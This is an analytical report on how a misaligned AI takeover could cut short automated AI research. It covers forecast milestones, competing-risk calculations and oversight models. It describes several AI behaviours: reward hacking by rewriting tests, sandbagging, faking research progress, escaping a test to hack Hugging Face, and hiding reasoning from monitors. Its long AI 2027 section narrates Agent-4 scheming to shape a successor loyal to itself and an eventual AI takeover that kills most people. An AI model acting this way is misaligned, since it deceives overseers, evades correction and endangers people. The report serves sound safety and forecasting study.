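# Misaligned AI takeover as a possible interruption of automated AI research

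## What full automation of AI research is and what counts as a takeover

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems for the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. In 1964, I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing, wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. This was speculation for decades, but by 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

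People might not stay in charge of automated AI research throughout, although forecasts of where it leads usually assume they will. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would gain decisive power, and people would be unable to stop them. If that happened partway through the period a forecast covers, the later milestones might never be reached, or might be reached without people in charge.

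### The work of AI research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports the workshop's findings and divides the work of AI research between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve a share of the company's computing power. The engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments that models learn from. This work leads to a training run, in which thousands of chips train a model on data, sometimes for three months or more.

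Toner and colleagues also sorted the tasks into four levels of increasing difficulty: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark for the top two levels, so evidence about AI's ability at those levels may appear only shortly before AI can do the whole job.

AI has advanced most on tasks whose results a computer can check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described agents that did the equivalent of three to twelve months of useful human work on software projects with automatic tests that take few resources to run. The same agents made poor choices in research that required judgement, and Greenblatt thought their judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work independently. Forecasters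 call the missing skill "research taste", which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

### The feedback loop and its limits

A better AI system is, in effect, a larger and faster research staff, which can build a still better system, and so on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) describes this loop and examines how far it could run. The lead author works at GovAI, an AI governance institute, and the co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

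An automated research staff could be very large. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI agent produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

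Several things push the other way. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run takes as long as it takes. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and here the argument has some mathematics behind it. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues model progress as

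*dA/dt = A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much progress extra labour buys. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so *E = kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β or, put differently, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Below 1, progress fades.

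Historical estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

This evidence is weaker than its precision suggests. The estimates cover three subfields of AI research, and for two of them the 90% range for *r* extends well below 1. They also come from years in which computing power grew alongside software, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from more computing power. The step *E = kA* holds only after full automation. Until then, the work people still do can limit the speed of the whole process, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old pace, research would run only five times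 as fast.

Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about which of these forces would be stronger. Some expected each advance to speed up the next. Others expected capabilities to level off even as AI automated more and more of the research, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. Toner and colleagues doubted that early data would settle the disagreement, since each camp could explain a contrary result as temporary.

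If an explosion happened, Chan and colleagues see three ways it would add to the risks of AI. First, capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Second, people could lose oversight of the research, because taking less part in it would give them fewer chances and less expertise to find faults. A misaligned system could then tamper with the training of its successors. Third, checks on power could weaken if one state or company could out-think and out-act all the others. Loss of oversight bears most directly on takeover, and it can begin well before AI research is fully automated.

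### Milestones on the way to full automation

Most definitions of research automation are based on how much the work would slow down if either the people or the AI were removed.

The earliest milestone in common use is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to code. People still choose the experiments, and faster coding helps less and less once a company lacks the computing power to run everything it can code. After that point, the pace of research depends largely on research taste, according to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

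AI research parity applies a similar test to the whole of AI research. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra introduced the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence by comparing it to farming, where yields would collapse without tractors but fall to zero without farmers, because no machine farms by itself. Cotra defines adequacy as the point when machines can first make any progress without people; parity as the point when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people; and supremacy as the point when people only get in the way, as they now do in chess. In Greenblatt's version, a company reaches parity when it would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. People may still be better than AI at many important subtasks at that point.

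Full automation is a stricter standard than parity. Cotra's test, from Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, is that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Greenblatt sets the limit at about 5%. Cotra calls the 25% figure fairly arbitrary and warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast. Greenblatt's estimates change much less, from a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 to 26% for full automation, presumably because Greenblatt expects AI to progress quickly from one to the other.

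The choice of threshold also affects whether a takeover counts as early. If a company would lose 15% of its pace without its human researchers, it has fully automated its research by Cotra's test but not by Greenblatt's. A takeover by its AI systems at that point would come after full automation under Cotra's definition and before it under Greenblatt's.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project treats a SAR as able to automate AI research completely. But the definition compares AI alone with people alone, so an AI could meet it even if the company's staff still added something to what the AI achieved.

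Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research. Cotra's example is a single system that is better than Einstein at physics and better than Kissinger at statecraft. People disagree about how far this is beyond full automation of AI research. Some of the Georgetown participants thought it obvious that AI able to do AI research would do well at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data or slow trial and error in each field. This matters for takeover because seizing power requires skills that aren't needed to train a model.

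None of these tests requires that people have left. In Cotra's picture of full automation, researchers still set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, for teams of thousands of AI agents. Conversely, a company may hand its agents research tasks, the review of results and many of the decisions while its progress still depends heavily on its staff. This gradual handoff determines what AI systems are in a position to do, whereas the milestones measure how much the research would suffer without people.

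### Misalignment and takeover

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals, or acts on tendencies, that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". A system can be misaligned, as this one was, without having a plan or posing much danger.

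Reward hacking is a common form of misalignment in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests so that they always pass. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such loopholes are now a leading concern among people who design AI evaluations. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

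Scheming is more deliberate, because the system hides misaligned goals and waits for a chance to act on them. In the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), a fictional system called Agent-4 deceives its overseers by behaving obediently while it secretly undermines them and prepares to shape its successor. An agent that rewrites its tests, as far as anyone can tell, pursues only a good score on its current task, and a reviewer who reads the code can catch it.

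The clearest recent definition of takeover comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. He gave it at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and the journalist Paul Wells (2026) quoted it in *Driverless*. In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. High office would not help, since Christiano put Donald Trump in the same position as everybody else. Because the definition does not mention violence, a takeover that killed no one would still count, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

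A human coup that uses AI differs from an AI takeover because the AI does what its owners want, even if the coup leaves most people just as helpless. Chan and colleagues point out that a leader who automates the main functions of the state needs fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover and the concentration of human power as separate challenges. The line can blur, since some loss-of-control scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) involve a person instructing the AI to undermine human control. The cases differ in whose goals prevail once the AI has the power, so the event is a coup if the owners can still call the AI off.

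Loss of control is a much broader term than takeover. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it to cover any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, a definition that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls a loss of control "strict" only if it is both permanent and global, and calls lesser cases "bounded". OpenAI's agents fell far short of a strict loss of control in 2026 when they got out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

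Even a permanent loss of control may fall short of a takeover, which would also require the AI systems to be in charge. Cotra describes a loss of control as "unrecoverable" when no person or organisation controls a population of AI systems and the US military could not destroy or recapture it. Such systems might survive indefinitely while governments continued to govern everything else.

Most accounts place full automation of AI research before a takeover. Cotra's main route to an unrecoverable loss of control begins with full automation, passes through a rapid intelligence explosion and ends with broadly superhuman AI that escapes human control. Christiano, interviewed in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), likewise expected people to lose control at some point during such an explosion. But Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in a narrow field such as hacking long before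 it does so in general, and a company can give its AI a great deal of access while that AI still lacks research taste. Two questions therefore need answers. How would a possible takeover change the expected path of AI progress, and could one happen before AI research is fully automated?

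## How a possible takeover changes forecasts of AI progress

A forecast that gives AI research a 50% chance of full automation by a certain year could account for all possible interruptions, including a takeover, or assume that nothing interrupts the research. Most published dates assume no interruption, though forecasters vary in how clearly they state this.

### What the published dates leave out

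In spring 2026, Greenblatt's median date for AI research parity was early 2031. Greenblatt wrote in a Redwood Research post that the forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but "(mostly? probably?) don't take into account aggressive policy responses" meant to slow AI down, and that this was possibly a mistake. Greenblatt does not mention takeover in the post, so it is unclear whether the 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 accounts for a possible takeover before then.

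In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt gave a 35–40% chance of a takeover by 2040 and expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. These estimates do not show how much of the takeover risk comes before full automation, which a forecaster would need to know to adjust the automation date.

In a November 2026 forecast for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition covers slowdowns that people choose. The forecasters treat misalignment as a danger that follows the SAR's arrival. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would put people in an extremely bad position.

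The group's mathematical model has the same gap. It simulates how far AI can automate coding, then research taste, and then how quickly AI improves itself once human researchers are obsolete. None of these stages depends on who controls the AI. The forecasters adjust the results by judgement, and in December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. The main reasons he gave in the AI Futures Project's post were that the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short.

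A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for a possible takeover, though a forecast of how quickly AI could improve can reasonably leave it out.

### Takeover as a competing risk

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. If a patient in a cancer study dies in a car crash, nobody learns when the cancer would have returned. They call the crash and the relapse competing risks because an observer sees only whichever comes first.

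Suppose full automation arrives at a constant yearly rate *f* and takeover at a constant yearly rate *k*, and neither affects the other. The chance that neither has happened by time *s* is e^(−(f+k)s). Over the next short interval *ds*, automation arrives with probability *f ds*. Adding up these chances from now until time *t* gives the probability that automation has arrived by then with no takeover before it:

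*P(t) = f/(f + k) · (1 − e^(−(f+k)t))*

The fraction is the share of cases in which automation eventually comes first. The part in brackets is the chance that either event has happened by time *t*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose automation would have a 50% chance of arriving within two years if takeover were impossible, which makes *f* about 0.347, and takeover has a 10% chance of happening in any year, which makes *k* about 0.105. The fraction *f*/(*f* + *k*) is then 0.767, and the bracket (1 − e^(−2(*f* + *k*))) is 0.595. Their product is a 46% chance that automation arrives within two years and before any takeover. There is a 14% chance that takeover comes first within that time, and a 40% chance that neither happens. The median time to automation rises from 2.0 years to about 2.3. If the process continues until one of the two happens, takeover comes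 first in about 23% of cases.

The same calculation with other yearly risks gives these results:

| Yearly risk of takeover | Automation first, within two years | Median date of automation | Takeover comes first in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2.0 years | 0% |
| 2% | 49% | 2.1 years | 6% |
| 10% | 46% | 2.3 years | 23% |
| 30% | 37% | none | 51% |

The risk of takeover has little effect on the forecast date of full automation. A yearly risk of 10% delays the median date by about four months, much less than the difference made by how full automation is defined. But at that risk, people lose control before full automation in nearly a quarter of cases, which the small delay barely reflects. At a yearly risk of 30%, there is no median date because takeover comes first in more than half of cases.

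The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no slowdown, but the same formula can include one. Suppose governments also had a 10% chance each year of stopping AI research for good. The chance of automation within two years would then fall to 42%, and the median would move to 2.9 years. The share of cases in which takeover comes first would also fall, from 23% to 19%, because a halt would sometimes prevent the takeover. A real slowdown would probably be temporary, so this calculation overstates its effect on the date of automation. Still, a slowdown could matter as much to the forecast as a takeover.

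To use the formula, a forecaster also has to decide when a takeover has happened. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland put the scenario's point of no return at the end of 2027, although its AI systems do not act openly against people until 2030. By Christiano's definition, which depends on whether people could still stop the AI, the takeover happens at the end of 2027.

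### When the risk is highest

The yearly risk of takeover is unlikely to be constant. An AI that cannot finish a research project without help probably cannot seize power either, and the risk should grow as AI systems gain ability and access. If Greenblatt's 35–40% risk of takeover were spread evenly over the years to 2040, it would come to between 3% and 4% a year. With a median of four and a half years until automation, takeover would then come first in nearly a fifth of cases. The actual share is presumably much smaller, because the takeover Greenblatt described on the Dwarkesh Podcast involves AI systems that are already well beyond human ability.

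If the 10% yearly risk in the illustration applied only in the last six months before automation, takeover would come first in about 5% of cases and the median would move by less than two months. If all the risk came after automation, the median would not move.

A possible takeover would considerably change forecasts of what follows full automation. Suppose Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) normally arrives one year after full automation, and there is a 23% chance of a takeover during that year. The median date for full automation stays two years away, but the median date for TED-AI arriving with people still in charge moves from three years away to four, and in 23% of cases that outcome never happens.

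Subtracting one published median date from another can overstate how long that dangerous period lasts. In spring 2026, Greenblatt's median dates for AI research parity and TED-AI were about three and a half years apart, but Greenblatt's median estimate of the time between them was about 1.75 years. Both milestones could arrive very late, and these possible delays add up, so the median date for TED-AI is later than the median date for parity plus the median gap. At a yearly takeover risk of 10%, the chance of takeover would be 31% over three and a half years and 17% over 1.75 years.

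A model by the AI research group EleutherAI describes how the risk of takeover might grow as AI does more of the research. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two kinds. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative labour makes that generation harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, although developers and well-behaved AI systems sometimes produce uncooperative successors by accident. Monitoring and repair can turn uncooperative labour back into cooperative labour, but they increasingly depend on help from AI.

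Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of AI labour, above a somewhat arbitrary danger threshold of 10%. Halving the leakage, or making monitoring and repair three to six times as effective, would bring it just below the threshold. In the median run that fails, uncooperative behaviour passes 20% when AI supplies ten times as much research labour as people do, about 1.4 years after AI and people supplied equal amounts. In the fastest failures, it passes 20% when AI supplies only twice as much, about five months after they were equal.

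These ratios can be compared with the definitions of full automation. When AI and people contribute equally to the pace of research, losing either would slow it by about half, which is roughly AI research parity. When AI contributes twice as much as people, losing the people would slow research by a third, so it is not yet fully automated by Cotra's 25% test. At ten to one, the loss would slow research by about 9%, which passes Cotra's test but exceeds Greenblatt's limit of 5%. The fastest failures therefore begin before full automation, and the median failure begins when research is fully automated by Cotra's test but not by Greenblatt's.

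Passing 20% is not a takeover, and the dates assume that AI labour doubles every five months. EleutherAI also treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which it does not do today. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how the risk could develop than for predicting when. In the model, whether people keep control depends on whether oversight keeps up over a long period, not on a single moment of handoff.

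### How the absence of a takeover changes the odds

Forecasters sometimes ask when AI research will be automated, assuming no takeover happens first. This assumption removes some possible futures and changes the mix of those that remain. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of a takeover before automation is 30% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 350 of the 500 fast ones and 475 of the 500 slow ones reach automation without a takeover. Fast futures make up only 42% of those, down from half. Forecasters who make this assumption should therefore expect automation somewhat later than they otherwise would.

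This result depends on fast progress being much more dangerous per year. If automation takes one year in the fast case and five in the slow case, the chances above imply a yearly risk of 30% in the fast case and about 1% in the slow one. If the yearly risk were 10% in both, the slow futures would be exposed for longer, and 41% of them would end in takeover before automation, compared with 10% of the fast ones. Fast futures would then make up 60% of those that remain. Longer exposure has the same effect in the constant-rate illustration. In the cases where automation comes first, the median time to automation is 1.5 years rather than 2.0, because the longer automation takes, the more often a takeover happens first.

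With these durations, fast progress would have to raise the yearly risk about fivefold to offset the shorter time at risk. That is plausible if the danger comes mainly from research moving too fast for people to follow. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems make this worse by building more and more of the training environments themselves. If the danger came mostly from a leak or an attack that could happen in any year, slow progress would leave more years in which one could happen.

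The possibility of takeover also distorts how people judge forecasters. If fast progress tends to end in takeover, forecasters who predicted fast progress will look worse than they deserve in futures where people are still in charge and able to check the forecasts.

### What a takeover would do to the research

The formula above assumes that a takeover ends progress toward full automation, but research could continue under AI control. If it continued at the same pace, the date of full automation would not change. In the 10% example, the possibility of a takeover therefore delays the median date by zero to about four months, depending on how likely a takeover is to stop research.

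An AI with secure control would have reasons to continue AI research, since better AI could help it protect its position and pursue whatever goals it has. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the systems keep improving themselves. Continuing would be harder after an early takeover. At AI research parity, people still account for about half the pace of research. If an AI seized power at that point, milestones would probably come later than forecast unless it deceived or coerced human researchers into continuing their work. After full automation, losing human researchers would not cause this delay.

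The AI might also choose to go slowly. Once people could no longer take back control, it would lose little by waiting until it was very sure of success. It would also have a strong reason to wait if it were unsure what its successor would want. Some people argue that an AI with cosmic ambitions would hurry, since the expansion of the universe puts a few more galaxies out of reach every year. Lifland rejected this argument on AXRP because those galaxies are a very small fraction of what the AI could have.

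### Whether an AI could align its successor

A misaligned AI that builds a more capable system faces the same risk as the people who built it, which is that the new system may have different goals and take power from its maker. In *AI 2027*, the fictional system Agent-4 holds back some of its progress in capabilities to gain time to work on the next system's goals. It cannot hold back much while its developer has rivals. Lifland thinks even a two-month lead could be very large during an intelligence explosion, so an AI that stalled would risk being overtaken. After a takeover, competition would be weaker and the delay could be much longer.

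It is uncertain whether the AI would solve alignment. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected to Lifland that if alignment is very hard for people, it is probably hard for AI too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are related, but thought Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much high-quality thinking into the problem as human researchers could.

Giving a new model the intended goals may also be a different task for an AI than for people. People want a system to have goals that they chose, whereas an AI may only need to pass on the goals it already has. Training has already produced those goals once, so training a similar network in a similar way might produce them again. Greenblatt described an accidental case of a trait persisting on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Google DeepMind found that its models constantly lamented their own failures. The cause was data used in an early stage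 of training, and the habit survived even after researchers filtered out every example that looked depressed. Greenblatt took this as a sign that deep properties pass from one generation of models to the next. The example supports the idea that traits can persist, but a gloomy manner is very different from a goal as specific as loyalty to the previous model.

Copying a goal may not be enough either. Filan pointed out that if Agent-4 wants power for itself and copies that goal into Agent-5, Agent-5 will want power for Agent-5. The two systems would then be rivals, even though their goals are in one sense identical. In the scenario, Agent-4 avoids this problem by building a successor that aims to make the world safe for Agent-4, but this is a new goal and therefore harder to instil than a copied one.

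Lifland also mentioned a suggestion that an AI could improve itself in small steps and check at each step that its goals had not changed, as a person might while slowly becoming more intelligent. Filan doubted that this fits how companies train large models, since they usually train each larger network from scratch.

The difficulty of aligning a successor affects when a misaligned AI might attempt a takeover. Lifland thinks such an AI would usually do better staying inside its company than escaping. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, an escaped AI could be caught, and an AI that stayed might come to advise both the company and the government. But an AI that cannot shape its successor loses its chance to take over when the company replaces it, which Lifland thinks might be the strongest case for trying to escape. If so, difficulty in aligning successors would make early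 attempts more likely, including attempts before full automation, by systems that are less capable and therefore more likely to fail.

AI systems that share their developers' goals could face the same difficulty. Greenblatt can imagine a company handing its safety research to careful, well-meaning systems, which later report that they cannot align the next generation in time. If people listened, progress would then slow without a takeover. But staff might instead decide that the warnings were a habit picked up in training, and train the systems to be more optimistic. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, would also have been sceptical of the warnings, because current models tend to repeat whatever opinions their training has given them.

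### When reported progress is false

Forecasters depend on companies' reports of what their AI can do, and AI systems increasingly help to produce those reports. Greenblatt described a scenario in which AI systems run OpenAI's research and care mainly about getting a high score. Making a better model is hard, so they pretend to have made one and hide this from the company. The company's reports would then show full automation arriving early, even though progress might have stalled.

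False reports could also make AI look less capable than it is. If a system like Agent-4 held back its work, forecasters would push their dates out just as the danger grew. Several of the AI Futures Project's November estimates would be unreliable if AI systems had reason to distort the data in either direction. One extrapolates from staff reports of how much AI helps them and points to a SAR in mid-2028. Another extends a graph of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks and points to late 2027.

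Such a deception could last only for a limited time. A company can check many kinds of capability directly, by testing whether a program runs faster or a model solves more problems, and customers and outside testers would notice if a supposedly better model was no better. Greenblatt similarly argues that ordinary cheating does less harm to capabilities research than to safety research because so much capabilities research is easy to check. False reports about safety are therefore the greater worry. They would leave the forecast dates roughly right but the estimated risk of takeover too low.

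### When people stop the work

A failed takeover attempt could delay automation if it frightened people enough to stop, and so could a milder event such as a bad test result. On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. In a statement quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Jain linked the problem to an improvement in the model's persistence in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

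OpenAI had already paused some of its work on a model called Astra in August, but that pause is a weaker example of a delay caused by misalignment than the September decision. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can be that good at hacking and still do only what its users ask. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned.

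OpenAI's research was far from fully automated at the time, so misalignment can delay AI products long before any system could take over. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A missed release is also weak evidence about research inside a company, which can keep using a model that it withholds from customers. Other companies do not have to wait either. Days before OpenAI announced its August measures, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

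A few weeks' delay to one model hardly affects a forecast measured in years. Long or repeated delays matter more. A 20% chance of an incident that stopped all frontier research for a year would push back the average date of automation by about ten weeks. Stricter routine checks could cause a similar total delay over many releases. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its tighter requirements were slowing its releases.

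Removing the cause of misbehaviour could take longer than repairing one AI system. In EleutherAI's model, if new systems often turn out uncooperative by accident, only a large slowdown restores cooperative behaviour. People would usually see some warning, since observed misbehaviour tends to rise with unobserved misbehaviour. But for every run that ends well, another that looks almost the same ends badly. A company that waited for clear evidence could therefore stop too late, while one that acted on weaker evidence would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

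## AI 2027, a scenario in which takeover follows automated research

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about how AI systems might automate AI research and then take power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, roughly month by month. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. AI has already taken over the work of research in both, but people lose control in only one.

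### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses each one to build the next. The AI Futures Project measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

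| Date in the scenario | System | Multiplier | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Run the research, with AI as an assistant |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Manage teams of AI agents |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Guide the research, but no longer write code |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Account for half the pace of research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Barely follow what is happening |

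Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human engineers at setting up and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. This is the earliest point in the story at which people could permanently lose control of an AI system, and it comes before AI has fully automated even coding. But the finding doesn't show that Agent-2 would try to escape, and AI 2027 casts doubt on how well it would cope over the following weeks. Chinese spies steal a copy of Agent-2 in February.

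Agent-3 automates coding completely in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and people still have to choose which ones to run. But OpenBrain can now quickly build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks, including research taste.

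By June, removing the human researchers would slow research by 50%, and removing the AI would slow it by 90%. OpenBrain is therefore well past AI research parity but still far from full automation by either Cotra's test or Greenblatt's. It reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone in August, with a multiplier of about 25. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, and each copy is a better AI researcher than any human. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

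### How Agent-4 becomes misaligned

OpenBrain's Spec describes the goals and rules its AI should follow, but OpenBrain cannot put these directly into a neural network. It can only reward behaviour that looks right. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at long, difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a few subjects where OpenBrain can check the answers, it equally rewards claims that merely appear honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever tendencies score best. In *AI 2027*, it likes completing tasks and advancing AI, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might treat regulations.

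Misalignment develops over several generations. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people. Agent-3 covers up failures and tells staff what they want to hear, but it has no plan to deceive them. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI might at first gather resources or impress people only in order to be helpful. Reasoning back to that purpose each time takes computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training could gradually remove this step, leaving the AI to pursue resources and approval for their own sake. The AI Futures Project calls this a best guess, and researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

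The takeover happens after research is fully automated, but some of its causes arise earlier. Agent-3 is already misaligned in the spring of 2027, when people still contribute a great deal to the research, and it then helps to test and monitor Agent-4.

The story also depends on a change in how OpenBrain's systems reason. From March 2027, they reason partly in long lists of numbers instead of English. These lists can carry more than a thousand times as much information from one step to the next, but people can't read them. As far as its authors knew in 2025, no leading company used this method in its best models. AI 2027 concedes that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story considerably more optimistic, if the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in English that accurately reflects their thinking.

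### Why OpenBrain does not stop it

Two pieces of evidence suggest that Agent-4 is deceiving the company. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to them. Noise should make them worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a safer system.

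OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because each piece of evidence could be a false alarm and DeepCent is only two months behind. They also depend on Agent-4, which handles much of the company's daily work and its cybersecurity. Agent-3 still checks every line of code, but it is much less intelligent than Agent-4, and OpenBrain has only about ten experienced alignment researchers on the project.

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The evidence is the same in both, so AI 2027 evidently treats the decision as one that could go either way. It also says it is very plausible that a real company would not catch a system like Agent-4 at all.

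### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals do not change. Its main job is to design Agent-5, which it secretly designs to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 can do most of this work openly, because research on aligning Agent-5 with Agent-4 looks very similar to research on aligning it with the Spec. When people ask for explanations, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for them.

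Agent-4 begins by working out how very small neural networks function, then applies the same methods to larger ones and eventually to itself. It rewrites much of its own network as computer code, producing Agent-5. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to monitor it, and Agent-4 is on its side.

Within weeks Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month when people could plausibly control their future. AI research became fully automated in about August, roughly four months before people lose control. At Agent-4's pace, well over a decade of ordinary algorithmic progress happens in those four months.

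Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that December, but people could probably still switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons and far more physical power. Agent-5 cares much more about succeeding reliably than soon, so it continues to give good advice while people hand it more of the economy and the armed forces. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, arrange for a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 to replace them both. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

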